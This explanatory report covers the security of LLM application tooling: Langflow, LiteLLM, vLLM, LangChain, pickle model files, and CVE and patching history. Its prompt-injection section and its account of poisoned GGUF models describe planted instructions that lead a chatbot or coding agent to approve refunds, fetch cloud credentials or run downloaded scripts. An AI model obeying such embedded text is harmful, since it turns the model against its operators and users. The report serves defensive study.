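# Security practices and standards for tools that build, deploy and monitor LLM applications

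## What are LLM application tools, and what does securing them mean?

LLM application tooling is the software that developers use to build, deploy and monitor applications based on large language models (LLMs), which produce text in response to a written prompt. A company that wants a support chatbot on its website usually builds it with existing tools, including a framework that connects the model to the company's documents, a server that routes calls to the model and a service that records the application's activity. Much of this software is open source and only a few years old. It handles customers' questions and internal documents, and it stores credentials for other systems. Securing it means preventing outsiders from running code on the machines that host it, reading that data or spending the owner's money.

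Practitioners call this field LLMOps. *Transitioning from MLOps to LLMOps* (Pahune and Akhtar, 2025) treats it as a branch of MLOps, the practice of automating and managing the life cycle of machine-learning models. Both names echo DevOps, the practice of building, releasing and running software through automated, controlled pipelines. According to CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source software for cloud computing, machine-learning teams built a parallel set of tools because DevOps tools couldn't handle versioned data or models that drift. LLM tools could become a third set, unseen by the people who govern the others. CNCF gives no figures for how often this happens, but the history is a reason not to assume that LLM tools follow established DevOps practices.

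### The kinds of tool

Four kinds of tool perform most of the functions of a running LLM application. Registries and experiment trackers, which machine-learning teams used before LLMs became popular, keep records of the models the application uses.

| Kind | Job | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Connects models, data and tools into an application, through code or a visual editor | LangChain, Langflow, Flowise |
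| Gateway | Passes an application's calls to one or more model providers and holds the keys for them | LiteLLM |
| Inference engine | Loads a model and answers requests with it | vLLM, SGLang, Ollama |
| Monitoring platform | Records, displays or grades an application's model calls | Langfuse, LangSmith, Opik, Braintrust |
| Model registry and experiment tracker | Keeps versions of models and the results of training and test runs | MLflow |

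A product can fit more than one of these rows. Langfuse has launched a gateway, according to its *AI Observability & Application Tracing*. The permissions described in MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* cover provider keys and gateway endpoints as well as experiments and models. A monitoring platform that adds a gateway may also start to hold provider keys, so a product's label is a poor guide to what an attacker could steal from it.

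### One question, followed through a chatbot

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support chatbot that a parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. Weeks earlier, the shop's engineers compared several models and recorded the results in MLflow, which still stores those experiments and the registered model versions.

The question first reaches the builder, Langflow, where the shop has drawn its application as a flow, a chain of components. One component searches the refund policy, another looks up the order, and another calls a model. The Langflow server runs each component's code and stores the flows in a database. It also handles two kinds of API key, as Langflow's *API keys and authentication* explains. A Langflow API key lets the website start the flow, while component API keys let the flow use outside services such as the model provider or the order database. Langflow can store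 the component keys encrypted. Deleting one from Langflow does not cancel it with the service that issued it, so a stolen copy keeps working until the shop revokes the key there.

The flow now builds a prompt from the question, the policy passage and the order record, and sends it to the gateway. LiteLLM gives applications a single address for more than 100 model providers. The chatbot identifies itself with a virtual key, which can have its own budget, rate limit and list of permitted models. The gateway then calls the provider with the real provider key, the secret string that lets its holder use the provider's service at the owner's expense. LiteLLM's *Quickstart* describes two more secrets. The salt key encrypts the provider keys that staff enter through the web interface. The master key gives full administrative control and, by default, is also the password for that interface. A database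 beside the gateway stores the models, keys and spending records.

If the shop rents its model, it sends the prompt to the provider. If the shop runs its own model, an inference engine such as vLLM computes the answer using the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The engine keeps the weights and the text of every prompt in progress in memory, and it may hold its own access key. A large model can run across several machines. According to vLLM's *Security*, traffic between those machines is insecure by default, and operators must put the machines on an isolated network.

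LiteLLM can send its logs to a monitoring platform, where they form a trace, a stored record of one request that remains after the customer has the reply. A trace in Langfuse captures the exact prompt, the model's response, the delay and any tool or retrieval steps in between. LangChain, the maker of LangSmith, calls each step a run, collects the runs of one operation into a trace and links the traces of a longer conversation into a thread. Engineers want this detail because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Langfuse's *What does a good trace look like?* notes that automated graders read the recorded input and output of individual steps, so they need the detail too. The drawback is that a trace stores the complaint, the order record and the policy passage together, so someone who can read it can see the order record without breaking into the order database.

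### What counts as a flaw

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the design, implementation, integration or operation of an LLM system that an attacker can exploit or that someone can trigger by accident. A publicly known vulnerability normally gets a unique identifier called a CVE number. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the process. After someone finds a flaw, a numbering authority assigns the number. That authority can be the software's maker, an open-source project or a research group. A published record needs only the number, a description and one public reference. A CWE number classifies the type of mistake, so many CVEs in unrelated products can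 share one. For instance, CWE-918 is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending a request to an address the attacker chooses.

Severity scores usually come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and run from 0 to 10. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives 7.5, or "High", to a flaw in vLLM installations that span several machines. An attacker can exploit the flaw over the network without an account, unusual conditions or help from a user, all of which raise the score. The entry is titled "Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment" (ZeroMQ is a messaging library), but it rates the impact on confidentiality and integrity as none and the impact on availability as high. The only harm counted in the 7.5 is therefore disruption of the service, which a reader can't tell from the number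 alone.

CISA lists flaws that attackers are actually using in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. An entry requires a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Scanning for the flaw and demonstration code do not count as exploitation, but an attack on a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set out, does. An entry is therefore evidence that attackers have tried to use the flaw, but not always that there was a victim. By early September 2026 CISA had added seven more flaws, including one in LiteLLM, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

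Authentication checks who is calling, and authorization decides what that caller may do. Langflow has built-in authentication and offers role-based permissions as an optional plugin. Authentication can also leave parts of a server unprotected. vLLM's access key protects addresses under a few path prefixes, but the server answers requests to others without the key. Among the unprotected addresses, `/invocations` runs the same model for anyone who can reach it, and `/update_weights` can alter the model. vLLM's documentation describes this limitation and advises operators to put a filtering proxy in front of the server.

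CVE-2026-48746 was worse because it let callers reach even the protected addresses without the key, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026). OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) gives it a severity of 9.1 and shows no KEV listing. Under the broad definition of a vulnerability, the bypass and the unguarded addresses are both weaknesses. But a weakness that the maker documents as a known limitation may never receive a CVE number, so anyone comparing products by CVE count would miss it.

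Remote code execution is an attacker's ability to run chosen code on someone else's machine over a network. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768, a flaw that lets outsiders run Python code on a Langflow server without logging in. At the shop, such an attacker would be running code on the machine that decrypts the component keys to use them, and could probably read the keys too.

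The software supply chain is everything that reaches a finished program from elsewhere: the packages it depends on, the release pipeline that turns source code into a published package and, for LLM applications, the model files. CVE-2026-48746 came partly from this supply chain. GitLab traces it to a class of web servers and to the way Starlette, a web framework that vLLM is built on, relies on them. Flaws like this can make vLLM vulnerable even if its maintainers write their own code carefully.

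### A yardstick from DevOps

Mature DevOps provides a security standard for these tools, including six practices that are concrete enough to check: requiring a login upon installation, storing secrets in a vault, granting narrow permissions, controlling releases, patching quickly and getting outside review. The examples here only illustrate these practices. Determining whether LLM tools as a group do worse than other software would require counts and comparisons.

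Tools should have secure defaults, which are protective settings that are on from the start, such as requiring a login on a new installation. LiteLLM's gateway will not start without a master key. In MLflow, the operator has to turn on authentication with a launch option, and the built-in administrator account then has the published password `password1234` until someone changes it.

Secrets belong in a vault, a dedicated store that releases them only to the programs that need them, and the owner should be able to replace them after a leak. LiteLLM's *Production rollout* tells operators to keep the master key there. The salt key, which encrypts stored provider keys, is harder to replace. It can't be rotated in place, and changing it makes every stored provider key unreadable until staff re-enter those keys. Langflow provides a script that re-encrypts stored credentials under a new key.

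Permissions should cover only what the task requires. If the shop's chatbot uses a virtual key with a $100 budget, a thief who steals that key can spend up to $100. This protection depends on the setup, though. Without a database, LiteLLM cannot accept virtual keys, and it keeps serving requests after a global budget of $100 has been spent, with only one warning at startup. A Langflow API key has all the permissions of the user who created it, and on a single-user server that user is always the superuser.

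Controlled releases depend on both the maker and the user of a tool. The maker should publish only through an automated pipeline, after a second person has reviewed the change. The maker should also attach a provenance record, which is a signed statement of the source code and pipeline that produced the package. The user should install a known version. LiteLLM asks production users to fix an exact version or image digest (a fingerprint of the file) and to verify its signature. But the one-line installer in its quickstart downloads and runs whatever version of the script is currently on the project's main branch.

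On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which ranks repairs by whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they gain. Federal agencies have three days to fix a KEV flaw on a publicly exposed machine if attackers can automate the attack or take total control, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. They have 14 or 60 days for lower-risk flaws. Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, reports that agencies have 180 days to start meeting these deadlines. In some cases they must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch, since patching doesn't remove anyone already inside. The directive doesn't bind private companies, but they can use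 three days as a benchmark for patching an exposed gateway.

Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust, quoted in SecurityWeek, objects that nobody can patch everything and says that removing excess privileges limits the damage from unpatched flaws. That seems right, and is a good reason to judge a tool on its permissions as well as its patching speed.

In an outside review, people who did not write the code look for flaws in it. The security firm X41 found CVE-2026-48746 while auditing vLLM's source code. The flaw had been there since version 0.3.0, and vLLM fixed it in 0.22.0. Reviews like this add to a project's CVE count, so a reviewed project can look less secure than one nobody has examined.

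### Where prompt injection fits

All of these flaws are in code or settings, whereas prompt injection works on the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define it as causing the model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in a document, web page or email that the application later feeds into the prompt. Jailbreaking is a narrower term that usually means getting a model to break its safety policies.

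At the shop, a customer might attach a delivery note containing a hidden instruction to approve the refund. If the chatbot follows it, every tool in the chain has still worked as designed. The attacker who runs Python on the Langflow server exploits faulty code and doesn't need to influence a model. A maker can fix faulty code with a new release, but no update to the builder or the gateway reliably separates the shop's instructions from the customer's text, because the model receives both as one prompt. Defenders therefore also limit what the model can do if someone manipulates it.

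The two problems can occur together, as in a case described in vLLM's documentation. An operator can switch on a demonstration tool, off by default, that runs Python code written by the model. The code runs inside a container, a sealed-off environment on the host machine, but the default settings do not isolate the container's network. Suppose the hidden text in the delivery note tells the model to write a program that requests the address 169.254.169.254, where many cloud machines collect temporary credentials. If the model writes the program and the tool runs it, the request may succeed. The program might also reach internal services that accept connections without any check. The documentation presents this as a risk and does not report an attack.

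An attacker needs both the injection and the open network to get far. The injection lets an outsider influence what runs in the container, and the network lets the injected program reach other systems. vLLM suggests that production users build their own stricter sandbox. The model would still be as easy to mislead, but the sandbox would remove most of what an attacker could gain by misleading it.

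## What flaws are found in tools for building LLM applications?

Most published flaws in LLM application tools are coding mistakes that web developers have made for decades, such as running untrusted input as code. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* from 295 advisories in GitHub's database of flaws in open-source packages.

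The researchers searched the database for LLM-related keywords and kept the matches from January 2025 to January 2026. The keywords included general terms such as "llm" and "embeddings", model makers such as OpenAI, tools such as LangChain, Flowise and vLLM, and MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools). The matches covered 133 packages. Because a keyword can appear in an advisory about unrelated software, the researchers then read each package's documentation and judged that 84 packages, with 226 advisories, exist mainly to run or coordinate LLMs. Another 16, with 34 advisories, are general tools that often appear in LLM applications, such as the database Milvus. The other 33, with 35 advisories, have little to do with LLMs.

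The advisories carry 99 different CWE numbers. These are the ten most common:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | The program runs an attacker's text as code | 24 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | An attacker's text becomes part of a command | 22 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | The program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, which can run code hidden in it | 22 |
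| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | An attacker's text becomes part of a command to the operating system | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | A web page runs an attacker's script in another user's browser | 19 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | A crafted file name reaches files outside the permitted folder | 18 |
| Inefficient regular expression (CWE-1333) | Crafted text makes a pattern search extremely slow | 14 |
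| Allocation without limits (CWE-770) | A caller can claim as much memory or other resources as it likes | 12 |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) | A request uses up the machine's capacity | 11 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | An attacker's text becomes part of a database query | 11 |

An advisory can have several CWE numbers, and the counts include the 35 advisories about unrelated packages. In a random sample of 100 advisories that excludes those packages, injection is still the most common flaw, and missing authentication is more prominent. About two-thirds of the full set had a high or critical severity rating, and about a fifth had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

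Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of a new class of coding weakness specific to LLMs. This is plausible, but it is partly a result of their method. Whoever files an advisory picks a CWE number from an existing catalogue, so a new kind of mistake would probably be filed under the closest existing label. For example, an advisory for the library spacy-llm is correctly labelled as code injection, but its standard fields have no place to record that the attacker's text enters through a prompt template.

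Two of the researchers independently labelled the 100 sampled advisories to capture such routes, using the 2025 list of the top ten LLM risks from OWASP, a software-security foundation. An advisory could get several labels. They applied "supply chain" to 44 advisories, "excessive agency" (giving a model more autonomy or permissions than is safe) to 20 and "prompt injection" to 18. In seven advisories, prompt injection appeared with both excessive agency and careless handling of the model's output. In one of these, an attacker's prompt changes what the model passes to a tool, and the tool runs it without any check.

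The OWASP supply-chain category covers risks from tools and dependencies in general, so the 44% figure doesn't mean that attackers had tampered with 44 packages. The weakness that most often accompanied it was operating-system command injection, which is usually an unintentional mistake in a package's own code. Every framework is a dependency of the applications built on it, so the supply-chain label could fit almost any flaw in a framework. The figure for prompt injection is more informative. The researchers found an attacker's input manipulating a model in fewer than one in five advisories.

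The keyword search will have missed advisories that don't mention LLMs, even if the affected package is part of many LLM applications. The database is limited to open-source packages, so it probably omits flaws in hosted monitoring platforms and flaws that companies announce only in their own bulletins. Because the researchers did not collect advisories for ordinary packages in the same way, their counts can't show whether LLM tools have more flaws than other software.

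### Flaws that need a model

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) calls a vulnerability "LLM-in-the-loop" if an LLM's action triggers it. The model might write the harmful code or query, choose a tool or its arguments, or produce output that the program then displays or interprets unsafely. In CVE-2023-29374, for example, a LangChain component for solving maths problems ran code the model had written. CVE-2024-6587, a server-side request forgery flaw in LiteLLM, doesn't qualify because the attacker controls the request directly through an ordinary parameter, without involving the model.

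The researchers searched three public databases for vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a bug-bounty platform for AI software, and found 2,888 distinct ones. Five people reviewed the records by hand and judged 2,772 of the vulnerabilities unrelated to LLMs, 75 related to LLM systems but exploitable without involving a model, and only 41 (1.4%) LLM-in-the-loop, meaning that exploiting them involves a model. The reviewers left out doubtful cases, so the true number may be higher, but Ma and colleagues report a similar result for an older dataset, in which 11 of 1,229 vulnerabilities needed a model.

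This 1.4% and the 18% for prompt injection probably differ because the two teams counted different things. Shifat and colleagues sampled packages connected with LLMs and labelled the risks they saw. Ma and colleagues started with a wider range of AI software and required the model to be a necessary step in the attack. In both studies, an attacker could exploit most of the flaws without influencing a model.

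The 41 exceptions tend to be serious, with 21 rated critical. In 20 of the 41, the program executes code or an expression that the model generated. Seven others involve database queries that the model wrote, and another seven involve its use of tools.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI repair tools could fix these flaws, pairing five tools with four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2-Codex. A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every test attack and the software's normal functions still worked. On average, the pairs repaired about 26% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws, compared with 37% of the other flaws in LLM systems. The best pair repaired 22 of the 41. Newer models may do better, so the difference between the two groups is more interesting than the success rates.

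Part of that difference may come from the kinds of software involved. Before adjustment, the odds of repairing an LLM-in-the-loop flaw were 0.58 times the odds for the other group. When the researchers adjusted for all their control factors together, the ratio rose to 0.78, but they report no margin of error for it. These flaws also seem to take more work to fix, since the developers' own median patch changed 43 lines, compared with 14 for the other group.

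LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, ran database queries written by a model, so an attacker could get the model to write one that created files on the server (CVE-2024-12911). An AI repair tool's fix failed because it filtered for dangerous words and rejected harmless queries containing the word "attach". The developers instead used an SQLite control that checks each action before it happens. This blocks the dangerous action however the model words the query, while still allowing ordinary reads.

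### Langflow: running code as a feature

Langflow, the visual builder in the shop example, has also had difficulty separating permitted code from dangerous code. It is popular, with more than 145,000 stars on GitHub by March 2026. Users can change the Python code behind each component and run it on the server. Sunkavally (2025) calls this "remote code execution as a feature" in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an article from the security company Horizon3. Langflow deliberately did not sandbox that code, so a login was the main barrier between a stranger and the whole server.

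Langflow is hard to secure because many people use it to run code on the server, which would be a bug in most web applications. At each endpoint (an address where the server accepts requests), the developers have to determine who is calling, whether that person may run code, and where the code came from. A mistake at any endpoint can let an outsider do everything a legitimate user can.

What counts as a flaw is also not always clear. Sunkavally considers four critical CVEs from 2024 questionable because they seem to assume that the attacker already has a login or that the operator has turned off authentication. Sunkavally also doubts that Langflow's distinction between regular users and superusers means much when any regular user can run code on the server.

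CVE-2025-3248 was a clearer case. Langflow had an endpoint that checked whether a user's Python code was valid, and it didn't require a login. The endpoint executed any function definitions in the submitted code. Executing a definition doesn't run the function's body, but Python immediately evaluates other parts, including default values and decorators (wrappers attached to a function). An attacker could take over the server by putting code in those parts. If authentication was enabled, the attacker could also read the superuser's username and password from the server's environment variables, which are settings that a running program receives from its host.

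Horizon3 reported the flaw on February 22, 2025, and had to follow up through several channels. Langflow's developers merged a fix on March 5 but didn't release it until March 31, in version 1.3.0. For those 26 days, anyone could see the fix in the public repository, while people who installed the latest release were still vulnerable. A third party published an exploit on April 9, two days after the CVE record appeared. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on May 5, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025).

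The fix required a login to use the endpoint, but the endpoint still executed the code it was supposed to check. Attackers also kept looking for servers without the fix. In November 2026, 19 months after the release of version 1.3.0, Intruder collected social media posts describing an attacker who used CVE-2025-3248 against a decoy server to look for AI service keys.

### The flaws of 2026

The next major flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was in a Langflow endpoint that intentionally lets visitors run published flows without an account. The server should run the copy of the flow in its own database. But according to GitLab, the endpoint also accepted a replacement flow from the caller and ran any Python code in it, again without a sandbox. The login requirement from 2025 did not prevent this because it applied to a different endpoint.

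The security company Sysdig set up decoy Langflow servers within hours of the March 17, 2026 advisory. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records the first attack about 20 hours after the advisory was published, although no exploit code was public. The advisory named the endpoint and described the mechanism, which apparently gave attackers enough detail to build an exploit. The first four network addresses to attack sent identical code, and Sysdig thinks one operator was probably behind them. Within about 25 hours of the advisory, a more capable attacker had started copying environment variables, which on a Langflow server often include provider keys and database passwords.

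Sysdig sells software that detects such attacks, so it has an interest in presenting patching as too slow. Its evidence also comes from decoys and doesn't show how many real servers attackers broke into. Still, the timestamps are strong evidence that attackers moved quickly. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates the release of version 1.9.0, which fixed the flaw, to April 14. That was nearly four weeks after the first attack, so an operator who waited for the release needed other protection in the meantime, such as blocking the endpoint.

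In July the code-checking endpoint was a problem again because Langflow's automatic login feature, on by default, logged people in as superusers without a password. IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, explains in *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* that an attacker could request a superuser token from this feature, valid for 365 days, and use it at the code-checking endpoint. The login requirement from 2025 therefore did not protect a default installation from anyone who could reach the server.

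IBM disclosed this combination on July 17 as CVE-2026-9198 and released version 1.10.1 to fix it. CISA warned on August 4 that attackers were exploiting it, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns of Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Tomcat Vulnerabilities*. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency also issued an alert, *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*. The number of victims is unclear. Sunkavally wrote in 2025 that most Langflow servers on the internet had authentication enabled. If that was still true, the attack would have worked against a minority of them.

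Version 1.10.1 closed the automatic login hole but left another open. After the March flaw, the developers added a check meant to stop public flows from executing code, using a list of forbidden components. The list omitted several components that can run code, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13448* (2026). An outsider could therefore exploit the public endpoint again, although the severity score of 8.1 reflects a more difficult attack. The record for this flaw covers versions through 1.10.1 and appeared on the same day as the record for CVE-2026-9198.

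From August 19 to 31, CrowdSec saw attempts from 275 network addresses to exploit CVE-2026-33497, a path traversal flaw in the endpoint that serves profile pictures. The flaw lets an outsider read files on the server, including the secret key that signs login tokens. Version 1.7.1 had already fixed it, but operators whose key had leaked also needed to replace the key. On September 1, Arghire reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768, the flaw that lets outsiders run Python without logging in. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) described exploitation in September, and eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported further attempts in October.

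Langflow 1.13.0 came out on October 22, and on October 28 IBM disclosed four of the flaws it fixes. Two have a severity score of 9.8, and attackers can exploit them without an account. CVE-2026-93680 lets attackers bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 lets them run code. Both affect every release from 1.0.0 through 1.12.8, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). Version 1.12.8 came out on the same day as 1.13.0 but still had both flaws. IBM offered no workaround, so operators had to move to the 1.13 series.

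A third flaw, CVE-2026-110193, lets someone with a low-privileged account make Langflow's AI assistant generate or submit component code that runs operating-system commands. If the assistant's model writes that code, the flaw is an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as Ma and colleagues define it. As with Langflow's older flaws, the server runs code that it should have rejected.

Neither of the two critical flaws was in CISA's catalogue on October 30. The catalogue contained six other Langflow flaws, the latest of which, CVE-2026-9198, was added in August. The profile-picture flaw was still missing two months after CrowdSec saw attempts to exploit it, so an operator who patches only what is in the catalogue would have skipped it. Metasploit, a public toolkit for security testing, already had a module for the authentication bypass on that date, but the module only lists the tools a server offers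 and doesn't run code.

### Do the repeats share a cause?

Many of the flaws exist because the tools were designed to run users' code on the server without isolating it and to log everyone in as a superuser by default. This design is convenient and fairly harmless on a laptop that nobody else can reach, but on a server open to a network, it lets a stranger run code on it.

The code-checking endpoint is the best evidence that the developers could have avoided some of these flaws without giving up that feature. After the 2025 fix, any logged-in user could still run code through it, which IBM later treated as a separate vulnerability. IBM's *Code Injection Vulnerability in Code Validation Endpoint* says the remedy was to remove the execution step and only compile the code, which translates it without running it. That bulletin covers versions through 1.10.0, so the execution step remained for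 more than a year after the first fix, even though checking for errors didn't require it. Similarly, a public flow can run from the copy in the database, without accepting new code from a visitor.

Other flaws recurred because restrictions covered only some of the ways to run code. Langflow's Python interpreter component limited users to a list of approved modules but left Python's built-in functions available, which can load other modules. With automatic login on, an attacker needed no account to exploit this, according to IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection*. Operators could turn off custom components, but IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities* explains that a logged-in user could get around the setting because one component that runs Python lacked the check the others had. The list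 of components forbidden in public flows had the same weakness. Like the word filter in the LlamaIndex repair, each of these protections depended on developers anticipating every way to run code.

IBM took a stronger approach to CVE-2026-8057, a flaw in the creation of custom components. Langflow now compares a fingerprint of a component's code with known ones, and operators can let only administrators create new components. Approving known code is safer than trying to recognize bad code, because an omission from the list blocks harmless code instead of letting malicious code run. However, this protection works only if all component code goes through the check. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) describes three more code-execution flaws that IBM disclosed on August 24, two of which allowed a logged-in user to bypass such restrictions.

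The default login took even longer to change. Langflow's code included a warning that automatic login "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments", yet Langflow left it on by default through version 1.12.8 and turned it off in version 1.13. Two fixes in this area were also incomplete. According to IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal*, the developers left the default setting out of the list of modes that require a key, so the server treated unknown callers as its superuser under some configurations. IBM describes that flaw as an incomplete fix of an earlier one. It also describes one of the four flaws disclosed in October as an "incomplete remediation" of an automatic login control.

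These two decisions don't explain every flaw. The profile-picture flaw is an ordinary mistake that could occur in any web application, and so is the one described in *Langflow flaw* (Sandle, 2026), which lets an attacker write uploaded files to arbitrary locations. But Langflow's design makes such mistakes more dangerous. Someone who steals the key that signs login tokens can probably forge a superuser's login and then run code through the normal interface. A sandbox could have limited what the attacker's code reached, although it would not have fixed these bugs.

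Langflow's repeated failures at the same two endpoints are evidence of a design problem, because they happened after the developers had learned of the danger there. The 29 other Langflow flaws for which IBM published records on October 29 are weaker evidence, since a batch of that size may only mean that more people are looking for flaws.

### LangChain's serialization flaw

LangChain, the code framework, had a serious flaw in the functions that save program objects as data and rebuild them later. Its developers disclosed the flaw, CVE-2025-68664, in December 2025. LangChain labels its own saved objects with a reserved key, but the saving functions did not neutralize that key when it appeared in a user's data. When the application loaded the data, it treated an attacker's text as a LangChain object and built it.

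This is unsafe deserialization, the weakness that makes pickle files (Python's format for saved objects) risky. LangChain limited which kinds of object the loader could build, so the flaw didn't automatically let an attacker run arbitrary code. But the loader could fill in secrets from environment variables, and an attacker could use that to obtain provider keys. Some LangChain features save and reload parts of a model's reply, so an attacker could plant the malicious data through prompt injection. An attacker who could submit data directly didn't need a model, so the flaw fits both of the categories that Ma and colleagues distinguish.

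The LangChain developers corrected the saving functions, restricted what the loader builds by default and stopped it from reading secrets from the environment unless the programmer asks for that. They could fix the vulnerability without removing anything people relied on, because no legitimate user needs ordinary text to turn into a program object. Langflow's users need the server to run their code, so its developers can remove only unnecessary execution, as they did in the code-checking endpoint, and must still control every remaining way for code to reach the server.

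## What can go wrong when models are loaded and served?

Loading a model can run code that someone hid in the file, because many model files use Python's pickle format. LangChain's loader at least limited which objects saved data could create, whereas plain pickle has no such limit.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Python's loader carries them out in order and keeps the intermediate results on a stack. Most instructions put a number or a piece of text on the stack. But one kind names a module and a function, and the loader imports the module and puts the function on the stack. Another kind takes a function and its arguments off the stack and calls the function. Legitimate files need these calls. For example, PyTorch, the library behind most open models, saves a tensor (a grid of numbers) partly as a call to a function that rebuilds it.

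An attacker can create a model file that names `os.system`, a function that passes text to the operating system as a command. The loader then runs whatever command the file supplies. This happens before the loader returns anything, so checking afterward whether the file contains a model is too late. The file can also contain working weights, in which case the model loads normally and the operator sees nothing odd.

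PyTorch's restricted loading mode, `weights_only`, permits only functions on an approved list. vLLM's loader originally didn't use it, so a malicious model could run code on the server (CVE-2025-24357). The maintainers turned the mode on, but a second advisory followed because a malicious file could bypass it in PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports that malicious models could also run code through a flaw in software from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models.

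### Safer formats, scanners and signatures

Unlike pickle, Hugging Face's safetensors format has no way to encode instructions, so an attacker can't use a file to make the loader import or call a function. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is structured plain text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. The loader reads the header, checks that the positions fit the file and copies the numbers into memory. A bug in the loader could still be dangerous, but the loader does much less than pickle's.

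Safetensors protects only the weights, but a model usually comes with other files, such as settings, a chat template (a small script that arranges each conversation into a prompt) and sometimes Python code. The loading software may run that code if the operator allows it.

A November 2026 case involved GGUF, the pickle-free format that Ollama uses. The security company malspark scanned 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). In two of them, the attacker had attached a Windows remote-access program after the last tensor, in a part of the file that model software never reads. A later update to the chat template made the model begin every reply with a command that unpacks and starts the program. The other three gave AI coding agents instructions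 to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". Loading these files did not run the malware. A person or an agent had to run the command, so the attack is closer to prompt injection than to the pickle attack.

Safetensors would have blocked part of this attack, because its loader rejects a file with bytes that belong to no tensor. But safetensors models keep the chat template in a separate file, so an attacker could still put the instructions in that file.

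Model scanners look for such problems before anyone loads the file. A pickle scanner reads the file's instructions without running them and searches for dangerous functions such as `os.system`. A scanner that works from a list of forbidden functions has the same weakness as Langflow's list of forbidden components, because it misses any function its developers didn't think of. Scanners can also miss commands in damaged files. The loader runs each instruction as it reaches it, so a command near the start runs even if the rest of the file is broken, but a scanner may fail on the broken file and report nothing. A scanner that looks for known malware can miss a compressed program, because compression changes the bytes that a simple search would look for. The attacker had compressed the hidden program in one of the two GGUF models.

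Model signing lets users check whether anyone changed a model's files after the publisher signed them, much as a provenance record does for a package. The publisher computes a fingerprint of each file and signs the list with a private key, and the user checks the signature and fingerprints before loading the model. A valid signature doesn't show that the model was safe to begin with. The account that published the poisoned GGUF models could have signed both the original files and the malicious update. Signing therefore helps a company that already trusts a particular publisher, while scanning is more useful for models from unknown publishers. Neither signing nor scanning is a good reason to keep loading pickle files when a safetensors version exists.

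### Pickle between server processes

Inference engines also use pickle to send Python objects between the processes that run a large model. Pickle can convert almost any object into bytes with one line of code. If an outsider can connect to the port where a process listens, they can send a malicious pickle and the process will run the code inside. Version 0.6.2 of vLLM had this flaw in a function that takes messages from a queue, according to OSV's *GHSA-5vqr-wprc-cpp7* (2025), which gives it a severity of 9.8.

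The security company Oligo found nearly the same code in one engine after another. It started in 2024 with Meta's Llama Stack, which used a convenience function in the ZeroMQ messaging library that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces how the pattern spread. SGLang's vulnerable file began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The projects dealt with the flaw in different ways:

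| Project | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default | May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Kept pickle but added a check that the sender has a secret key | May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes | Unresolved when Oligo published |
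| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No fix | Unresolved when Oligo published |

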